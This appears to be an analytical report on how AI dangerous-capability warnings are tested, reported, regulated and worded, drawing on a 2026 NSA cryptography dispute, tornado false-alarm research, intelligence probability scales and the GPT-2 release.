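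Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. It has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, but the public learns much less about its work on unreleased American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei could not fully explain the secrecy. If the report is right, American officials have more power over releases than the British institute does, but the public can't learn from their findings.

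Private evaluators vary more in their independence from the labs. METR doesn't charge the labs but accepts free use of their models, as its researchers did for the Hugging Face inquiry. Security firms that a lab hires have a more obvious reason to please it. Payment is less of a problem when the tester's work is easy to check. If a hired firm wrongly confirms a flaw in an open-source program, for example, the program's maintainer can refute the claim.

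A tester's right to publish often matters more than who pays for the test. Suppose five testers examine a dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the lab hires one tester and must publish the report, the public is falsely reassured 20% of the time. If the lab hires all five and can choose which report to publish, the chance that it has at least one reassuring report to choose is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A lab that wanted to look impressive could choose the most frightening report. To prevent both, a lab can name its testers before they start and promise to publish their conclusions whatever they are, keeping the right to remove dangerous details but not to change the verdict.

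### What a report should contain

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what a developer should publish about each test of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. The developer should explain which threat the test concerns and how it scored the answers. It should also report which version of the model was tested, with which tools and safeguards, how uncertain the score is, and how human experts or other models scored. It should then explain how the result affects its conclusion about the danger, and what result would have changed that conclusion. A bad test can still satisfy STREAM if the developer describes it fully, but readers would at least be able to see its flaws.

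STREAM does not cover hacking, and system cards, the long technical reports that companies publish with new models, still leave out a lot about it. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that seven of the Mythos Preview card's 244 pages are about cybersecurity, and that they contain no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. The complaint is accurate, but it omits that Carlini and colleagues gave some of these figures in a separate post the same day. A reader had to combine the two documents to judge the claim.

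### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require AI companies to report on dangerous capabilities. They apply mainly to the developers of the most powerful models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Published documents | A safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same as California | Summaries, where they are needed to manage the risk |
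| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours | First report to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Lets the attorney general sue over false statements | Fines for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
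| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code is voluntary. A company that signs it promises to send the AI Office a detailed report before releasing a high-risk model and, with some exceptions, to have outside evaluators test the model. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does.

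California's ban on misleading statements covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban's scope. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and if the incident is a hack, the model must carry it out without meaningful human oversight. The ban would probably not cover a misleading claim about how many software flaws a model has found, and it might not cover one about a model that helps human hackers.

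SB 53 handles secrets sensibly. A company may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the originals for five years. Someone with the right authority can later check whether the secrecy was justified.

### The December dispute over cryptography

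On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited recent discoveries but did not name the affected codes. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the move. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare".

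On its own, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They could both be true, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. A weakness that doesn't put bank accounts at risk this month may still expose military secrets that must be kept for decades.

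The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. At that point neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the main post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The statement did not identify the affected code,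 describe the methods, give the exact dates of the discoveries, or mention a pause.

Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. A Reuters story dated December 7, which ran in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused. The sources said Google had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not discuss a pause but said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work was done and who saw the results.

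Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for delaying the disclosure of dangerous discoveries when defenders need time, but against slowing the research itself. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause may delay defenders without stopping their enemies. The article discloses that Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

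Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their statement, which is odd if both had already paused at the government's request. They may have paused unwillingly, or paused only their search for new weaknesses while still testing what their models could do.

According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worried instead that China would steal the labs' work and use it to make its own progress. A pause would leave less to steal, so it makes sense if theft is China's fastest route, but much less sense if Chinese researchers are close to finding the same weaknesses themselves. Better security at the labs would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research, but nobody has published evidence on how good that security is.

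The public can check very little of this. Anyone can read the official statements, and technically skilled people can see which codes a company's public servers accept. That will let them check part of Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to move their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027. The promise is some evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but quantum computers already gave them a reason to move.

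Outsiders can't tell which codes are weaker, by how much, or how much computing power an attack would take. VandeHei reports that the labs have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The discoveries therefore seem more like the AES speed-up than the HAWK attack, and no quick demonstration would show whether the labs are right. The labs could break a series of shorter keys chosen by outsiders, which would show how quickly the computing power needed rises with key length but would also reveal which code was weak.

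A commitment would have been much safer. The labs published no fingerprint with the statement, but on December 5 each could have published the fingerprint of a sealed description without revealing the code, the method or the date of discovery. Once the world had moved to newer codes, they could have opened the descriptions and let everyone compare them with the statement.

The NSA is probably the best available outside checker, because it employs many skilled codebreakers. Its warning is also more credible because eavesdropping agencies rarely urge people to abandon codes that may be getting easier to break. But it hasn't published what it checked, and its unexplained seeds from 2000 contributed to suspicion for 26 years.

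Anthropic published its other cryptography work that week openly. The results, released on November 30, concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum codes. Four days later Goldwasser could explain in public that the new quantum attack would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. Nobody outside the labs and the government could make a similar assessment of the secret findings. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes rumours in the meantime that AI had "cracked" encryption, apparently without grounds. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the December 2 warning, although its owners had no way of knowing whether the weakness affected them.

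Checking may soon become even harder. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would give it the first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If people reviewing the labs' results also needed clearances, most academic cryptographers would be shut out.

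## Deciding when to warn and how to word it

Outsiders couldn't check the NSA's warning, but it can be right to warn people even when the evidence is uncertain. People should hear about an unlikely disaster if it would do great harm and the precaution takes little effort or money.

### The warning threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency suspects criminals of preparing to attack a program that many hospitals run. Disconnecting the program for a weekend would cost the hospitals C = $10 million in total. An attack on connected hospitals would cost them L = $500 million. If the probability of an attack is p, silence costs pL on average and a warning costs C. The agency should therefore warn when

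p > C/L = 10/500 = 2%

The 2% threshold assumes that disconnecting prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would double to 4%. Some hospitals will ignore the warning, but that doesn't change the threshold, because they neither bear the cost of disconnecting nor get its benefit.

When the true chance is 2%, no attack follows 49 warnings out of 50, and the hospitals may stop listening. Call the cost of that lost trust K, and suppose it is $50 million per false alarm. The agency loses the trust only if no attack comes, so a warning now costs C + (1 − p)K on average. Setting pL greater than that gives

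p > (C + K)/(L + K) = 60/550 ≈ 11%

An agency that thinks an attack 5% likely should speak up if K is small and keep quiet if K is $50 million.

| Trust lost per false alarm (K) | Warn when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| $5 million | 3% |
| $50 million | 11% |
| $200 million | 30% |

An agency also loses trust when it fails to warn of a real attack. If that lost trust were worth $50 million, the 11% threshold would fall only to 10%, but if it were worth $500 million, the threshold would fall to about 6%. Whose losses the agency counts also matters, because its own embarrassment is much less important to the public than hospitals ignoring the next warning.

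Roulston and Smith (2004) applied the simple rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They valued an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600, which puts the threshold at 10%. Up to 90% of the alarms from a boy who followed the rule honestly could be false, but Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

Roulston and Smith then let the villagers' response depend on the warning threshold. In their simplest version, every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and the precaution costs almost nothing. If the boy warns only when the probability exceeds t, a fraction t of the villagers respond. The average loss they prevent is L × t(1 − t²)/2, which is largest when t = 1/√3, or about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

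That result doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because forecasters hardly ever have grounds for a probability as high as 58%. When Roulston and Smith made high probabilities rare and listeners very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5%. They also noted that nobody knew much about how intolerant real listeners were.

### What false alarms do to trust

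Much of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. A rate one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. This is the best evidence that K is large. But they did not observe whether people took shelter, so areas with many false alarms may have been deadlier for some reason their statistical model missed.

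Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimate implies that raising the false alarm rate by ten percentage points cuts the odds of acting by about 18%.

The same survey casts doubt on the usual explanation that false alarms erode trust, though. Nearly two thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare where they lived, although most areas had a false alarm rate above 50%, and their beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did. People probably didn't lose trust over false alarms they hadn't noticed, so something else about those counties may have kept them from sheltering.

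In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter. The sample was much larger than Trainor's but less suited to finding an effect, because false alarms made up almost 90% of warnings in the average participant's county. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 people in Japan after a tropical storm in 2023, also reports no significant effect, though a sample that size could miss a modest one.

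Experimenters can vary the rate of false alarms directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. A computer recommended salting when the chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Its rate of false alarms ranged from 68% in the 10% group to 53% in the 40% group.

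LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's argument might suggest, made no significant difference to the quality of people's decisions or how often they followed the advice. Telling people the probability of a freeze improved both. In the 20% group, the average expected cost per night was $1,050 for people who got only the computer's advice and $991 for those who also got a probability. The lowest possible was $920. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, so the people who got only the advice would have done better to ignore it and always salt.

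The participants were psychology students with only a small cash prize at stake, and the false alarm rates differed by just 15 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that giving a probability helps than that false alarms are harmless.

Missed events change behaviour too. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment in which people chose how much to spend on protection against extreme seasons. They spent less when the forecasts often raised false alarms. When the forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people spent more whether or not they had received a warning, because they had stopped trusting the reassuring forecasts. If an AI company wrongly calls a model safe, people could similarly stop trusting its later safety claims.

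Nautilus also describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, where a faulty siren raised eight false alarms in four years. Whenever it sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. People have good reason to distrust a siren that keeps malfunctioning, but a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of something that then doesn't happen may have made no mistake.

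According to Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a false alarm usually doesn't weaken the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, but many false alarms about the same hazard can wear people down. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) adds a similar condition, that people understand the basis for the warning.

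K is therefore probably above zero, but none of these studies estimates its size, and a warner can reduce it by explaining what happened. The weather evidence may also be a poor guide to computer attacks, because people find out within the hour whether a tornado arrived but may never learn whether an intruder was preparing to strike.

### Whether fear helps

Officials who worry about being ignored may be tempted to frighten people, and on average this works. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means that the average person who saw the message ended up more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message stressed how severe the danger was and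 how likely the reader was to suffer it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

Sean Lawson and three colleagues were more pessimistic about cyber warnings in *The Cyber-Doom Effect* (2016). They studied tweets about *American Blackout*, a 2013 National Geographic film in which a cyberattack leaves the United States without power for ten days. They concluded that such scenarios may encourage fatalism instead of preparation when they offer people little they can do. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues, without data of its own, that doomsday language distracts people from ransomware, spying and basic security. It responded to news reports that a British minister would say Russia was ready to "cripple Britain with cyberattacks".

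The disagreement is mainly about efficacy statements, which assure people that they can follow the advice and that it will work. Some psychologists had predicted that frightening messages without these statements would backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages were less effective than those with the statements but did not backfire. Their evidence is better than evidence from tweets because every study they included had a comparison group. People who tweet about a film are self-selected, and someone who jokes about the end of the world may still buy emergency supplies.

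But the research on fear draws heavily on health campaigns, in which a frightened person can get a vaccination or a test. Viewers of *American Blackout* could not repair the power grid, so Lawson and his colleagues may be right about that kind of warning even though the research in general contradicts them. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear worked better for actions people take once than for ones they must repeat. Telling a company to install a particular fix this week would therefore probably work better than telling it to stay vigilant.

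A warning can succeed by these measures whether or not it is true. For example, a company can exaggerate a danger and frighten customers into buying protection against it.

### Words, numbers and confidence

Anyone who issues a warning without a probability is making a hidden judgement about other people's costs. Roulston and Smith make this point about weather forecasts. A forecaster who announces only "frost" or "no frost" has chosen one probability threshold for everybody, whether they own an orchard or a car park. If the forecaster gives the probability, each listener can apply their own threshold.

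Words like "possible" are not much better. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national intelligence estimates, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

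Kent proposed fixed probability ranges for a few phrases. The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), does the same with a set of phrases that covers the whole probability scale.

| ICD 203 wording (2015) | Range | Kent's nearest phrase | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – | – |
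| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | – | – |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The scale is a great improvement on "serious possibility", but it is too coarse for rare disasters. The hospitals' threshold was 2% without any loss of trust and 11% with a loss of trust. Since 2% falls inside "remote" and 11% inside "very unlikely", a hospital given the phrase that covers its threshold could not tell whether the probability was above or below it. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level is even vaguer, since it would fit a probability of 3% or 60%.

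ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the estimate, which depends on the evidence behind it, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in a 50% estimate of whether a secretive group will attack. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that an attack is possible" may wrongly conclude that an attack is likely.

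Low confidence in an estimate doesn't by itself change the threshold for warning, but it makes further checking more valuable, because a few days of testing could move the estimate across that threshold. If waiting is dangerous, the agency can warn at once and say when it expects to know more.

Stating a probability has a drawback when the probability is low, as it is for most catastrophes. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above 17%. But when the chance was between about 17% and 23%, people who saw that number salted less often than people who saw only a temperature. LeClerc suggests that such a low chance may have made a precaution seem unnecessary. Overall, people decided best when they got both a probability and a recommendation.

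Comparing a risk with a baseline may also help. LeClerc cites an estimate that a smoker's risk of lung cancer is about 1.25%, which doesn't sound alarming until one learns that a non-smoker's is 0.22%. A careful warning gives both the absolute risk and the comparison, because "six times the risk" sounds just as frightening when the risk rises from one in a billion to six in a billion.

### Rewriting the Five Eyes warning

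The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On June 22, 2026, the heads of six of their cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to business leaders. They predicted that frontier AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

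The agencies named no attacker or event, gave no probability, and did not make clear what would have happened by the end of those months. AI models have become much better at hacking since June, but nobody can tell whether they have exceeded the industry's expectations, because the agencies never recorded what those were. The warning is too vague to score under the grading procedure for past warnings.

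Journalists filled some of the gaps in the agencies' warning. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) opened with the boost to offensive hacking, although the agencies had also expected defence to change. The headline of *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described models "specialized for cyber attacks" as only months away, but the agencies had not mentioned specialised models.

The statement is much better as advice. It recommends five practical steps, such as installing fixes faster and replacing software that its makers no longer support. The agencies admit that none of this is new. Most companies would benefit from these steps even if AI stopped improving, so the extra cost of following the advice is low, and even a small probability of the predicted threat is enough to justify it. The list also gives readers something they can do, and the research on fear suggests that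 this makes a warning more effective.

One of the agencies' claims was specific enough to turn into a forecast. They wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. A version that others could score might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> We estimate a 70% chance that by June 22, 2027, criminal and state hackers will be attacking newly repaired software flaws at least twice as fast as in 2025, measured by the median time from the release of a fix to the first recorded attack. If AI models had not improved since 2025, we would have put the chance at 20%. We have low confidence in both estimates because we have only a few months' experience with the newest models. If the median time has not fallen at all by that date, we will withdraw our claim that AI is shortening it.

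The last sentence is necessary because one failed 70% forecast would not show that the agencies had exaggerated. They therefore name a stricter result, no fall at all, that would make them give up the claim. They would also have to choose their data source in advance, since sources can differ on when the first attack occurred.

The rewritten version still has weaknesses. Attackers might speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody can observe how fast they would be if AI models had stopped improving, so the 20% remains a judgement. The forecast also covers speed rather than harm, so a reader who wanted to know whether hospitals would close would need a second forecast, probably with a much lower probability. Six agencies might struggle to agree on any number but could publish the range of their estimates.

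### GPT-2 and the value of a review date

A company that warns on weak evidence can limit the harm by announcing when it will reconsider. In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

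OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built and published their own copy. The delay therefore gained a few months at most, though OpenAI and outside researchers used the time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

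Whether this was inflation depends on which statement one judges. Delaying a research model by nine months did little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. OpenAI's fears fit later models better than GPT-2, and "too dangerous to release" was a stronger claim than its evidence supported. People still bring up GPT-2 when a lab withholds a model, which suggests that K was above zero here too. It would probably have been higher if OpenAI had never publicly revisited the question.

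### When experts expect a danger too late

Dangerous AI capabilities may arrive earlier than experts expect, so a warning timed to their forecasts may come too late. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 unusually accurate general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect an AI system to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

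The mistake matters for the warning threshold. The experts thought that a package of safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to about 0.4%. Suppose such a package cost 1% of the loss from an epidemic. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, it would cost more than it saved, because it could remove at most 0.3 percentage points of risk. At 1.5%, it would remove about 1.1 points and be just worthwhile. A government that trusted both the experts' estimate of the risk and their date would have planned to act about five years late.

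The experts may also have overestimated how much passing the test would raise the risk, since o3 and similar models gave novices no clear advantage in the mid-2025 laboratory trial. If passing raises the risk to 0.6% instead of 1.5%, the same safeguards would not yet be worthwhile.

This was not the only time forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a tournament the institute held in 2022, AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the general forecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Two examples don't show that experts always underestimate AI progress, and people who remember only the forecasts that were too slow will overlook the capabilities that have yet to arrive.

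If forecasters tie a warning to a test result instead of a date, it stays useful even when they get the timing wrong. The experts' estimate of 1.5% if a model passes the test could be used as soon as o3 passed, even though their forecast of when that would happen had become useless. This method works only if someone runs the test on every important new model and has decided in advance who will act on the result.

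### Registers of warnings and corrections

We can still score Ross Anderson's four-way forecast about Y2K because he published it with probabilities. Most warnings survive only in speeches and press releases, so the people who made them can forget the ones that failed. A public register would list each warning in its original words, with its deadline, its probability and the date when someone will grade it. Later entries would add the outcome and any correction without deleting the original.

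Forecasts can be scored even when some of them must stay secret. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and published the overall results without revealing the sensitive forecasts. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their main fault, which could be identified and corrected because the forecasts were scored, was underconfidence. They tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified.

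A register also discourages people from judging a warning by one outcome. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities must be wrong. One night without a wolf is almost no evidence against a 5% forecast, but a long record can be. If an agency issued 30 independent warnings at 10% each and the probabilities were right, there would be about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that nothing happened after any of them. At 2% each, it would take about 150 warnings to provide equally strong evidence. An agency that issues five major warnings a year would need 30 years to issue that many, so a useful register would have to combine the records of several agencies and companies.

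A record of past warnings would also have to include attacks that nobody warned about and reassurances that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise the safest way to keep a clean record would be to say nothing. Somebody other than the warner should choose the entries and grade them, for the same reason that an AI company should not choose which of its test reports to publish.

Corrections should appear next to the warnings they correct. Trainor and colleagues noted in 2015 that the US National Weather Service kept careful statistics on false tornado alarms but had no system for telling the public that an alarm had been false, or why. Mackie's briefing suggests that this misses an easy way to keep people's trust. A useful correction would quote the mistaken sentence, explain the error and go to everyone who received the warning.

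When a warning leads people to act, the agency also needs to record, before the outcome is known, what it expects investigators to find if the danger was real. In the hospital example, this could be malicious files on the disconnected machines or attempts to reach them over the weekend. If investigators find neither, the agency should tell the hospitals that too.
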